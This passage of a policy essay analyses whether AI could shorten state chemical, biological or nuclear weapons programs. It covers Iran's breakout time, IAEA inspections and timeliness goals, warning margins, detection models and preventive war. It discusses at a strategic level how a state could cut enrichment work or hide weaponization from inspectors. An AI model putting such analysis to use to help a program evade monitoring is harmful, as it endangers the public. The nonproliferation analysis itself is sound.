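|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15 years | 2.5 years | 17% |
| 4.5 years | 12.5 years | 3 years | 24% |
| 5 years | 10 years | 3.5 years | 35% |
| 6 years | 12.5 years | 4.5 years | 36% |

With the middle values of the usual ranges, discovery takes a third as long, but the whole project is only about a quarter shorter. The share saved doubles from the top row to the bottom one, although every row uses the same 18 months for Insilico. These shares are projections because the drug was still in trials. They also rest on one success that the company had an incentive to publicize, and a typical AI project may save less.

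The later stages of drug development take most of the time. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* estimates that human trials of cancer drugs take 10.8 years on average. If discovery usually takes 4.5 years before that and AI cuts it to 1.5, the whole project is about 20 percent shorter.

AI-discovered drugs have had mixed results in human trials. The same cancer review reports that nearly 90 percent of them pass Phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with 40 to 65 percent of drugs historically. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, AI-discovered drugs succeed about 40 percent of the time, the same as other drugs. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, also found no advantage in Phase II and too few AI-discovered drugs in Phase III, the large final trials, to analyze.

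If the Phase I advantage is real and the later phases stay the same, the chance that a drug entering trials wins approval would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.25, so a company would need fewer attempts for each approved drug. But many AI projects work on diseases that scientists understand well, where safety problems are less likely, so AI may not be the cause of the advantage.

Santoro (2026) argues that the search for new molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine. AI might still help with human trials. An analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, reported in Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026), suggests that AI tools could take months off recruiting patients, monitoring results and interpreting data. That would make little difference to trials that last a decade.

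Covid-19 vaccines show how much time a project can save without a faster design stage. The first ones received emergency authorization in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. Designing a candidate took very little time because researchers could build on years of earlier work. Most of the saving came from running trial phases side by side and starting to manufacture doses before the results were in, while governments carried much of the financial risk. A state that gave a weapons program the same priority could save time in these ways with or without AI, and an outside analyst might wrongly credit AI for the savings.

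A weapons program does not need regulatory approval, so the time after discovery is shorter than in drug development. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, an essay by the researcher Blekhman on delays in science, also lists ethics and biosafety approvals, data agreements, hiring and peer review among the factors that determine the pace of civilian research. A government could skip or rush some of these. If AI cut three years from discovery, it would shorten a 6.5-year program by 46 percent, compared with 24 percent for a 12.5-year program.

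But drug discovery is a search for something new, while weapons programs, as Bajema and Zarka note, tend to prefer proven methods. A state that starts from something well known skips most of the stage that AI shortened for Insilico. Iraq took five years from restarting its program to filling weapons, about as long as the discovery stage usually takes for a single drug. This suggests that Iraq did little discovery of this kind, and that AI therefore could not have saved it three years at that stage.

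A covert program also has to do without some of the help that drug companies get from hiring specialists openly, buying services from other firms and comparing their results with published ones. AI can replace only the part of the lost help that consists of information.

### What experts expected for biological weapons

Between 29 and 53 people answered each question on biological weapons in Bajema and Zarka's survey. A majority agreed that predictive AI could help with research if it had good data. Respondents also stressed that AI cannot replace practical skill with living organisms. From their own analysis of each stage, Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI helps most in early research, where much of the work is digital, and much less with weaponization, which has few civilian uses and so provides little data for a model to learn from.

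The study's findings on larger-scale production conflict. Survey respondents thought AI and automation would be a major help, especially to well-funded programs, but the study's separate trend analysis points to only a limited effect. The survey may reflect what experts thought possible over the next five to ten years, while the trend analysis may reflect what AI could do in 2025. This disagreement matters more for a state program than the agreement about early research. Production comes after research, and a delay in production would probably delay the first weapon, so faster research would bring that weapon forward only if production did not then take longer.

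Bajema and Zarka also expect automation to create new kinds of tacit knowledge. Someone has to learn how to run an automated laboratory and recognize when it has gone wrong. This would take a state some time at first, and in a program that lasts only a few years, automation might not save enough time to make up for it.

### Chemical programs

AI probably has less time to save in a chemical program, at least when a state uses a well-known agent. Bajema and Zarka note that existing methods already work well for many traditional agents, so a state has little reason to look for new ones. Iraq used chemical weapons about two years after it set up its main project. If research took a quarter of that time, doubling its speed with AI would save three months, or 12.5 percent, and even instant research would save only six months.

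The rest of a chemical program is mostly physical work, such as obtaining large amounts of chemicals, building or converting industrial equipment, and handling dangerous materials safely. Survey respondents, who numbered 17 to 34 for each chemical question, thought that AI could help run industrial processes but that it was an exaggeration to say it could automate most stages. Bajema and Zarka also write that automation in chemistry lags behind biology, whereas Zou told Hall that the experiments researchers can automate are mostly chemical. These claims may refer to different kinds of work, since a robot that runs small experiments is very different from an automated factory.

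The respondents agreed most strongly that AI could help design new molecules and predict their properties. A state that uses a known agent doesn't need this help. Developing a new agent takes more research, so AI could save a larger share of the time, but the state might still get a weapon later than if it had used a known agent. Suppose a program takes two years with a known agent and five with a new one, three of them for research. If AI halves the research time, the program with a new agent takes 3.5 years, which is 30 percent less than before but still a year and a half longer than a known agent would take without AI.

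## How nonproliferation diplomacy uses breakout time

The main target of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was an estimated breakout time of at least a year, meaning that Iran would need at least that long to get enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Breakout time does not include the time needed to design and assemble a weapon, but it suits diplomacy because analysts can calculate it largely from things inspectors can count, and an agreement can lengthen it by limiting those things.

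### How analysts estimate breakout time

For uranium, analysts first work out how much enrichment separates the state's existing stock from one weapon's worth of material. They divide that work by the amount the state's installed centrifuges can do in a given time, then add the time the state would need to set up its plants for the new task:

breakout time = (enrichment work still needed ÷ installed capacity) + set-up time

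Suppose, in invented units, that a state needs 120 units of enrichment work, its plants do 10 units a month, and set-up takes one month. Its breakout time is 13 months. If the state enriches its stock further for a civilian purpose, so that only 20 units remain, breakout time falls to three months. If it then doubles its capacity, breakout time falls to two months. Adding centrifuges can never bring it below one month, because set-up still takes that long.

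Uranium enriched to 60 percent is closer to the 90 percent typical of weapons than the percentages suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that turning it into weapons-grade material takes relatively little additional effort. A state can therefore remove most of its breakout time by stockpiling 60 percent uranium, without making any weapons-grade uranium.

Inspectors can weigh a state's uranium stock and count its centrifuges, but analysts have to judge how often the machines would break down and how long set-up would take. Errors in these judgments matter more when breakout time is short. An error of one week changes a one-year estimate by about 2 percent, but it can double a one-week estimate.

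### The IAEA's timeliness goals

Inspectors also need to know how quickly they should notice that a state has taken material out of peaceful use. The IAEA's timeliness goals set this target for one significant quantity of each class of material:

| Material | Examples | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| usable in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation | highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium | one month |
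| the same kinds of material inside used reactor fuel | plutonium in used fuel | three months |
| needs further enrichment or irradiation first | natural and low-enriched uranium | one year |

The goals roughly follow the IAEA's conversion times, so inspectors have longer to notice a diversion of material that would take longer to turn into weapon parts. The goals depend on the material rather than on the state's plants, so low-enriched uranium has a one-year goal even in a state with enough centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade in a few months.

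A state with a breakout time of one week could complete a breakout between two monthly inspections, so the IAEA could not rely on that schedule in Iran. Before June 2025 it inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

### The one-year target

The 2015 agreement, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped Iran's centrifuges, which reduced its enrichment capacity. It also capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) enriched to 3.67 percent, which increased the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium. Before the deal, the Obama administration put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Under the deal, it would stay at a year or more for at least ten years, if Iran used its declared plants.

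Political considerations shaped the one-year breakout target more than technical ones did. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the goal was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons." A shorter breakout time might have been enough for an air strike, but sanctions and negotiations take longer.

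US intelligence then thought Iran would also need a year for weaponization. Because Iran could do this work while it enriched uranium, its time to a weapon was about a year too. Breakout time was therefore a reasonable substitute for the time to a weapon while the limits held.

The limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, so breakout time would have begun to shrink that year even if every government had kept to the agreement.

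### From a year to a week

President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the deal in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA found that some of Iran's nuclear activities exceeded the deal's limits. Iran then shortened its breakout time by installing more centrifuges, building a larger stock of enriched uranium and enriching it to higher levels. In February 2021 it also ended the extra monitoring that the deal required, which left only the IAEA's ordinary inspections.

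The table sets out published US estimates for both clocks.

| Period | Breakout time | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the limits took effect | two to three months | about a year |
| under the deal's limits | at least a year | about a year |
| spring 2022 | as little as one week | about a year |
| just before the June 2025 strikes | probably less than one week | three to six months |
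| after the June 2025 strikes | no public estimate | nine months to a year |
| May 2026 | no public estimate | nine months to a year |

Between the deal and 2022, breakout time fell by about 98 percent, but the estimated time to a weapon did not change. Weaponization alone had come to determine how long a first weapon would take, so faster enrichment no longer shortened that time.

The fall in breakout time still mattered because Iran would have had to do less of the work in view of inspectors. Under the deal, enriching enough uranium for a bomb at declared plants would have taken a year, and inspectors could have noticed it early. By 2022 Iran could in principle have worked on the weapon in secret first and left the visible enrichment for the final week. Building a bomb would still have taken Iran more than a week in total, but other countries might have had only a week of clear evidence.

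The estimated time to a weapon then fell as well. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon. He did not explain his assumptions, and neither have the anonymous officials behind the later estimate of three to six months. The estimates may have fallen because Iran had learned something or because analysts assumed a cruder weapon. In 2024 US intelligence also dropped from its public assessments a sentence saying that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

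An unexplained change of six months or more in such estimates makes it hard to detect any effect of AI. If AI had helped Iranian engineers between 2022 and 2025, outsiders could not have separated its contribution from the other possible causes of the change.

Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges had a clearer effect. State Department officials said that if Iran returned to the deal's limits, its breakout time would grow but would still be less than a year. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, explained in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a breakout. The limits could remove centrifuges and uranium, but not the knowledge that had shortened breakout time. Iran had gained that knowledge by running the machines for years, not by reading about them.

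### Iran after the June 2025 strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In May, after two months of war, three sources told reporters that the US still estimated Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon. Brewer told Ynet that he was not surprised, because the latest US strikes had not prioritized nuclear targets and Iran still had all of its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew.

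Each estimate counts from its own date, so an unchanged estimate does not mean that Iran had been getting closer to a weapon since the previous summer. If Iran had started in May 2026, it would have a weapon between about February and May 2027, according to the estimate. If it had secretly started right after the June 2025 strikes, it could have finished by the summer of 2026, but US and IAEA officials reported no evidence of such an effort.

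The estimate also leaves out some of the damage, or at least cannot measure it well. Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, said these killings make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. "Knowledge can't be bombed," he said, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." His distinction resembles Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's between documents and tacit knowledge. If he is right, the time Iran needs to build a weapon depends partly on which people survived, which satellite images cannot show.

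U.S. officials disagree about how badly the strikes damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy described Iran's program as "significantly degraded", while the 2026 National Defense Strategy described it as "obliterated". Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites to assess the damage.

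The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its staff at the end of June 2025. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation a few days later. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

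That report, dated November 13, 2026, is the latest official account. The IAEA still could not find or verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, or about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. At 60 percent, the 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Seventeen months had passed since the inspections stopped, which is longer than the timeliness goals of one month for highly enriched uranium and one year for low-enriched uranium.

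Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use. This reflects missing evidence and does not mean that the IAEA thinks Iran has diverted the material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* recounts that in June Grossi had described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the strikes.

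Iran's enrichment capacity is also uncertain. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Sharifi reports in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that US and Israeli officials say Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a deep underground site.

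Outsiders therefore lack reliable figures for Iran's uranium stock and enrichment capacity, so they cannot now calculate its breakout time properly. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) states that Iran could turn its 60 percent uranium into material for nine or ten weapons "within weeks". It could do so only with enough working centrifuges. US and Iranian officials said during 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

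### Negotiations in 2026

Diplomats continued to bargain over Iran's enriched uranium stock and enrichment capacity even without an agreed breakout estimate. In talks two days before the February 2026 attack, Iran reportedly offered to pause enrichment for several years and not to accumulate enriched uranium. The United States wanted a longer pause followed by a "token" program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026). By October Washington was insisting on a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity. Any of these terms would lengthen breakout time, though none of those reported includes a target like the one-year goal of 2015.

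In June the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. A 60-day window for negotiating a full agreement ended in August without one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. The next month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. CBS News's *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* cites sources who said that by late November Iran was refusing to discuss its nuclear program unless the United States lifted its naval blockade and accepted six other conditions, and that the United States and Israel were considering another attack.

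In 2015 negotiators knew roughly how much uranium and how many centrifuges Iran had, so they could calculate how much each limit would lengthen breakout time. Negotiators would probably have to establish those numbers again before setting a new target for breakout time, and that depends on Iran letting inspectors back in.

### Two clocks with one name

Journalists often use "breakout time" for both the time to make the material and the time to build the weapon. Israel National News, summarizing a Reuters report on the intelligence estimate, wrote that Iran's "breakout time" remained nine months to a year, but that figure is the time to a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency's May 2025 figure of less than a week is a breakout time in the strict sense, the time to make the material.

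The June 2025 strikes made Iran's time to a weapon two to three times longer, raising it from 3–6 months to 9–12 months. Someone who mistook the later figure for a breakout time, and compared it with the earlier breakout time of one week, would conclude that the strikes had made breakout about 40 to 50 times longer. Confusing the two measures can also make a reader far too alarmed, if they think a one-week breakout time means a bomb in a week.

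Confusing the time needed to produce bomb material with the time needed to build a bomb can affect decisions about war. In March 2026, days after the second round of attacks began, CNN asked Grossi whether Iran had been days or weeks away from building a bomb, and he said no. The Arms Control Association estimated the two times separately, writing that before June 2025 Iran could have produced material for several bombs within a week and probably built warheads within six months.

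### Objections and replies

The most common objection to breakout time is that it leaves out weaponization. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes nuclear latency as a spectrum of technologies and skills. Breakout time measures little of this beyond enrichment. Two states with identical plants and stocks have the same breakout time, even if one has a trained weapons team and the other has never tried to design a weapon.

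Defenders of breakout time reply that it was never meant to measure everything. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the measure was useful for quantifying US goals and for structuring talks on enrichment. Concentrating on material is also practical, because enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can monitor. A small team could do much of the design work almost anywhere, so a limit on it would be very hard to verify.

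This is a good defense of breakout time as a tool for negotiators, but the measure also had a political use. The same official said that it helped in "selling" the deal and became "an important political yardstick" for judging it. Once politicians and voters treat breakout time as a measure of danger, it matters that the measure omits the stage that in recent years has determined how long Iran would need to build a weapon.

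The calculation also ignores sneak-out, or secret production. US intelligence long thought Iran was more likely to take this route, though neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of it. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure Tehran's nuclear weapons capability". Its October update is milder, saying that the estimate did not fully measure Iran's potential because it left out a possible covert program.

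In 2015, inspections were meant to cover what the breakout calculation left out. IAEA and US officials said they were confident they could detect a breakout at either declared or secret plants. This was more convincing while the deal's extra monitoring was in place. Iran ended that monitoring in 2021, and there have been no inspections at the bombed sites since June 2025. The new plant at Isfahan is neither fully known nor fully secret, because Iran has declared it but the IAEA cannot find it.

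Breakout time also assumes that the state has decided to produce weapons material as fast as it can, so a short breakout time does not indicate whether the state will do so. From at least March 2022 until June 2025, Iran could have produced a weapon's worth of material in about a week, yet US intelligence judged through 2025 that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons program.

The Institute for Science and International Security partly deals with this by scoring breakout time alongside other indicators. Its *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* gave Iran 157 points out of 180, with separate scores for hostile actions, hostile rhetoric, sensitive nuclear capabilities, lack of transparency and weaponization. Breakout time received 30 points, apparently the maximum. This shows another weakness, since a score at its maximum can't rise if the threat worsens. Weighing rhetoric against centrifuges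 is also a matter of judgment.

A defender could say that intentions are a poor basis for an agreement because they can change faster than plants can. In Iran, for example, the supreme leader who had held back the weapons program died in the first attacks of the 2026 war, and Sharifi reports that lawmakers and senior officials now call openly for a bomb. Opponents there argue that any attempt to build one would bring new strikes before it was finished. Their argument depends on a weapon taking long enough to build that other countries could notice and attack, so the time required may itself influence the decision.

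The last objection is that analysts have an incentive to use worst-case inputs. An analyst who overestimates breakout time may be blamed for a surprise, while one who underestimates it can say that the state chose not to act. Cautious assumptions that are each reasonable can together shorten the estimate substantially. Suppose a neutral estimate is eight weeks of enrichment and two of set-up. If the analyst assumes that a weapon needs 20 percent less material, that the plants work 25 percent faster and that set-up takes one week, the estimate falls from ten weeks to about six.

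Official estimates use qualifiers such as "as little as" and "probably less than" to show that they are near the fast end of the range. Leaving out these words turns a lower limit into a forecast. The State Department similarly described its 2022 weaponization estimate as the "fastest reasonable path" for Iran to overcome the gaps in its knowledge.

Planning for the fastest plausible case makes sense if the worst mistake is reacting too late. But reacting too early can also do great harm, for example if a government goes to war because it thinks a weapon is days away. Publishing a range with the assumptions behind each end would show readers how much of an estimate comes from caution. It would also help them tell whether a later change reflects new evidence about the state or a different choice of inputs.

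Breakout time covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2026 President Trump said that Iran might be turning to chemical or biological weapons because the United States had "shut them out with the nuclear". He gave no evidence, and Iran's foreign ministry rejected the claim. There was no official estimate, like those for enrichment, to check Trump's claim against.

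## What faster programs would do to warning

Other governments can stop a weapons program only if they notice it, agree on a response and carry it out before the weapon is ready. If AI shortens the program, they have less time to do this, and even a modest reduction can leave them with none to spare.

### The warning margin

The warning margin is what remains of the time to a weapon after others have detected the move, decided what to do and acted:

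warning margin = time to a weapon − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a weapon. Other governments need two months to detect the effort, three to decide on a response and four to make the response work. The total is nine months, which leaves a margin of three. If AI shortens the state's work by 25 percent, the weapon is ready in nine months and the margin is zero.

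In this example the margin is only a quarter of the state's time, so a small saving for the state can remove much of the margin others have. A 10 percent saving is 1.2 months, which is 40 percent of the margin. A state three years from a weapon would leave others a margin of 27 months, and a 25 percent saving would reduce it to 18. The same percentage saving therefore removes a much larger share of the margin when the state is already close to a weapon.

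The nine-month response time is invented, but estimates of how fast governments can react are in the same range. *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, a chapter of Andrew Coe's dissertation written with Muhammet Bas, estimates that after a reliable intelligence discovery the United States would need a few months to launch a limited campaign and up to a year to launch a full invasion. Sanctions and negotiations would probably take longer than a limited strike.

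AI can speed up a weapons program without reducing the margin between detection and a finished weapon. Suppose a program takes twelve months and others detect it only when the state expels inspectors, two months in. If AI saves a month of work before the expulsion, the expulsion and the weapon both come a month earlier, and others still have ten months to respond. If AI saves a month of work after the expulsion, they have nine. A saving reduces the margin if it comes after detection, or if detection depends on elapsed time rather than on a visible step.

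### Why breakout time could miss the change

Breakout time, the best-known public measure of a state's nuclear progress, might not change. Better advice from AI would add little to the output of working enrichment plants, which depends mainly on how many centrifuges they have. AI is more likely to speed up weaponization, which breakout time does not cover, because that stage involves more calculation, design and fault-finding.

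If the state in the example needs 12 months for weaponization and AI cuts that to nine, its breakout time stays the same, but the margin falls from three months to zero.

Outsiders would also have few ways to detect the change. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* notes that weaponization can take place in small laboratories and that monitoring has long focused on fissile material.

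If the state did its weapons work first, in secret, as Iran in principle could have done by 2022, faster weaponization would also leave less time for others to discover that work.

### Fewer chances to discover a program

Suppose that outsiders discover a secret program at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, which means that they need a little over three years on average. The chance that the program is still hidden after T years is

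chance of staying hidden = e^(−0.3 × T)

where e is about 2.718. A four-year program stays hidden to the end about 30 percent of the time, and a two-year program about 55 percent of the time. If AI cut the four-year program by a quarter instead of a half, the figure would be 41 percent.

Others also need time to respond after they discover a program. If they need seven months to decide and act, as in the first example, they have to discover a four-year program within its first three years and five months. They would do so about 64 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a two-year program. The average warning time, counting an undiscovered program as no warning, falls from about 20 months to about six. Halving a program's length therefore cuts the average warning by 70 percent, because a shorter program is less likely to be discovered before it ends and leaves less time to respond.

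The rate of 0.3 is also invented. Coe and Bas think it plausible that US intelligence would get definitive information about how far a program had progressed once every two to ten years, or 0.1 to 0.5 times a year. Their judgment is about programs the United States is already watching, and finding an unknown one is presumably harder.

The discovery rate would not be constant either, because outsiders are more likely to notice a program that is building a large plant than one whose scientists are working at desks. Suppose the four-year program has two quiet years with a discovery rate of 0.1 and two conspicuous ones with a rate of 0.5. Its chance of staying hidden is 30 percent, as before. If AI removed both quiet years, the program would be half as long, but its chance of staying hidden would rise only to 37 percent. AI that speeds up desk work would make a program harder to catch, but by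 less than the simple formula implies.

Secrecy has slowed weapons programs down. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who studies how states acquire nuclear weapons, says in IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017) that hiding a program creates inefficiencies and "gives you time to detect" it. His examples are Iraq and Libya, which both failed. North Korea also worked in secret and succeeded, though only after decades. AI could remove some of these inefficiencies, for example by answering questions that a scientist cannot safely ask a colleague abroad. It would do less about those caused by distrust inside the program.

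### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a formal model of the contest between hiding a nuclear program and finding one. They give the technologies that help a state hide and build a weapon a score, P, and the technologies that help others detect it a score, D. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

index = P − D

A positive index means that proliferators have the advantage. The model sets P at 20 and D at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30. P then grows along an S-curve, fast at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as how much material a plant can process. D rises by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. It rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 led to broader inspection powers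 for the IAEA.

The three AI scenarios differ in how fast P grows. In "Limited AI", the enabling technologies double about every three years, and AI models level off at roughly the ability of a capable graduate student. In "Disruptive AI", the technologies double every 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In "Transformative AI", they double every seven months, and P nears its ceiling by about the third year.

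The model then needs a rate at which states secretly try to build a weapon. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, by giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year. As a check, they count two secret programs that have begun since 1991, or about 0.06 a year. The expected number of undetected attempts per decade is the yearly attempt rate times the chance that an attempt goes undetected, summed over ten years.

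Each scenario was run with and without two changes. The first is a detection "moonshot", with three larger steps of 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and a detection system that responds more sharply to its lead. The second is opportunism, in which the attempt rate can rise to four times its starting value when proliferators have a clear lead, because more states would be tempted to try.

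| Scenario | Basic case | With detection moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of undetected attempts in the decade is 0.17, the chance of at least one is 16 percent. The chance is 33 percent if the expected number is 0.40, and 76 percent if it is 1.44.

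Most of these numbers depend on when P overtakes D. After that, an attempt has about a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, so undetected attempts add up at 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a year. P overtakes D after about 6.3 years in the Limited scenario, 4.4 in the Disruptive one and 1.1 in the Transformative one. Multiplying the years left in the decade by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the published results.

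The moonshot fails in the Transformative scenario for the same reason. It delays the date when P overtakes D by only about four months, compared with almost three years in the Disruptive scenario, where it halves the risk. Allison and Herzog find that when P is growing fast, bringing an improvement in detection forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement. If AI progresses as fast as in their last scenario, they think that controls on the technology itself, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a weapon, would achieve more than better detectors.

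They call the model a heuristic framework, not a prediction. Its inputs, such as a world total of 50 for "detection capability" and a concealment score of 20, are chosen values that nobody has measured. With a starting gap of 20 points instead of 30, P would overtake D sooner in every scenario and all the basic results would be higher.

The starting point also looks too optimistic. The steepness of the detection curve is meant to match the IAEA's target of about 90 percent detection, but with an index of −30, the formula gives an attempt only about a 1 in 180,000 chance of escaping detection. At the start of the decade, the model therefore includes almost no chance of a detection failure like the one in Iraq before 1991.

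The paper also contains a sign error. In Equation 2, the chance of detection rises as proliferators gain the advantage, the reverse of what the text describes. Equation 5 has the opposite sign and fits the text and the published results. The sign in Equation 2 would make slow AI progress the most dangerous case, with about 0.3 undetected attempts, and Transformative AI the safest, with about 0.05. The mistake therefore seems to be in the printed equation and not in the simulations.

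Allison and Herzog also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But by their own formula, this would lower the chance of escaping detection from 90 to 85 percent and so reduce the risk by about 6 percent. In their separate sensitivity test, lowering the minimum from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by about a quarter, which is consistent with the smaller effect.

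The model leaves out how long a program takes, which is its main gap on the question of warning. An attempt happens at a single moment and others either detect it or don't, so a two-year program and a ten-year program have the same chance of escaping detection. The model also leaves out the time others need to respond, so discovering a program a week before its first weapon was ready would still count as a successful detection. The results therefore describe how a technological lead might affect secrecy, but not how much warning a faster program would remove.

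### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

The model's opportunism term is a rough stand-in for how governments choose. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) describes four strategies. A hedging state develops the skills and facilities needed for a weapon but puts off the decision to build one. A sprinting state builds a weapon openly and as fast as it can, and a hiding state builds one in secret. In sheltered pursuit, a powerful ally's protection gives the state time to finish.

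A review of Narang's book from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2024) describes his theory of how states choose a way to get the bomb. The theory is a decision tree with questions about security threats, defense treaties, domestic consensus, vulnerability to intervention and superpower protection. Sprinting suits only a state that others cannot easily stop, though scholars had often treated it as the normal way to get a bomb.

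If AI shortened the time needed to build a weapon, hedging would become more attractive, because a hedger could wait longer and still have a weapon when it wanted one. Suppose a government wants to be able to finish a weapon within a year of losing an ally's protection. If the work takes two years, the government has to do a year of it in advance. If AI cuts the time to one year, it can leave all the work until the protection ends. Fewer states might then take provocative steps in peacetime, but others would have only a year's notice if one of them decided to build a weapon.

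Many states could be in this position. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang lists Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran among hedgers and says they have made the preparations needed to "exercise the option quickly if they decide to". These countries have very different plants and intentions, so the same AI system would not bring them all equally close to a weapon.

A hedger might also gain influence without building a weapon. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways an unarmed state's nuclear program can deter others, which it calls proliferation, delayed attack and doubt. In the first two, an enemy may fear that pressure will push the state to build a weapon, or that the state will build and use one after a war starts. Both fears are stronger when the state can finish quickly. The chapter also warns that seeking security through latency has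 many obstacles, and one may be that a state close to a bomb invites attack.

A shorter program would help a state that is hiding it, because the state would have to keep the secret for less time. Allison and Herzog expect states to hide when they think they can evade detection, and to pause, retreat or sprint if detection suddenly improves. A state that others discover halfway through may also be more tempted to finish openly if AI has shortened the remaining work. If other states needed nine months to respond effectively, a sprint that took a year would fail, but one that took eight months might succeed.

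In sheltered pursuit, warning matters less because the protector often knows about the program and tolerates it. Narang's example is Israel, which finished its first weapons in the 1960s partly because of tacit support from the United States. Faster work would still shorten the time such a state depends on its protector's tolerance.

Narang developed his categories to explain past choices, and nobody has tested them on states with advanced AI. They also depend on leaders judging their chances fairly well. A leader who believed exaggerated claims about AI might choose to hide or sprint even if AI saved too little time for either to work.

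### Preventive war

When the margin shrinks, other governments have to shorten the nine months they need to detect the program, decide and act, or accept that the weapon will be finished. They can detect and decide faster by relying on weaker evidence, or act faster by choosing an air strike over slow measures such as sanctions. Both make war more likely, and relying on weaker evidence also makes it more likely that the war is based on a mistake.

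Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models this choice. One state tries to get nuclear weapons while another follows its progress through incomplete intelligence. If they have no agreement, the observer waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. The program advances at random times, and the observer finds out at random times, so the same two states might end up with a surprise nuclear test, a crisis that passes or a war.

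The dissertation chapter sets out a similar model in full. The program has two stages, and in each year the state has some chance of completing the stage it is in. Once the observer knows that the program has reached the last stage, it prefers war if

λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (loss of power − cost of war) > 1 − p + c

Here λ is the chance that the program finishes in a given year, and δ is how much the observer values next year compared with this one. The loss of power is how far the observer's chance of winning a war would fall once its rival had nuclear weapons, and the cost of war is the total for both sides. On the right, p is the observer's present chance of winning and c is its own cost of war. The left side is the benefit of stopping the rival from getting the weapon. The right side is what the observer gives up by fighting this year, since it could otherwise demand favorable terms while the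 rival waits for its weapon.

An observer might have an 80 percent chance of winning a war now and a 70 percent chance once its rival has the weapon. If war costs each side 3 percent of what they are fighting over and δ is 0.96, the right side is 0.23 and the left side is 0.96 × λ. If the last stage takes five years on average, λ is 0.2, the left side is about 0.19 and the observer tolerates the program. If AI halves the last stage to two and a half years, λ is 0.4, the left side is about 0.38 and the observer attacks, even though the rival's intentions are the same.

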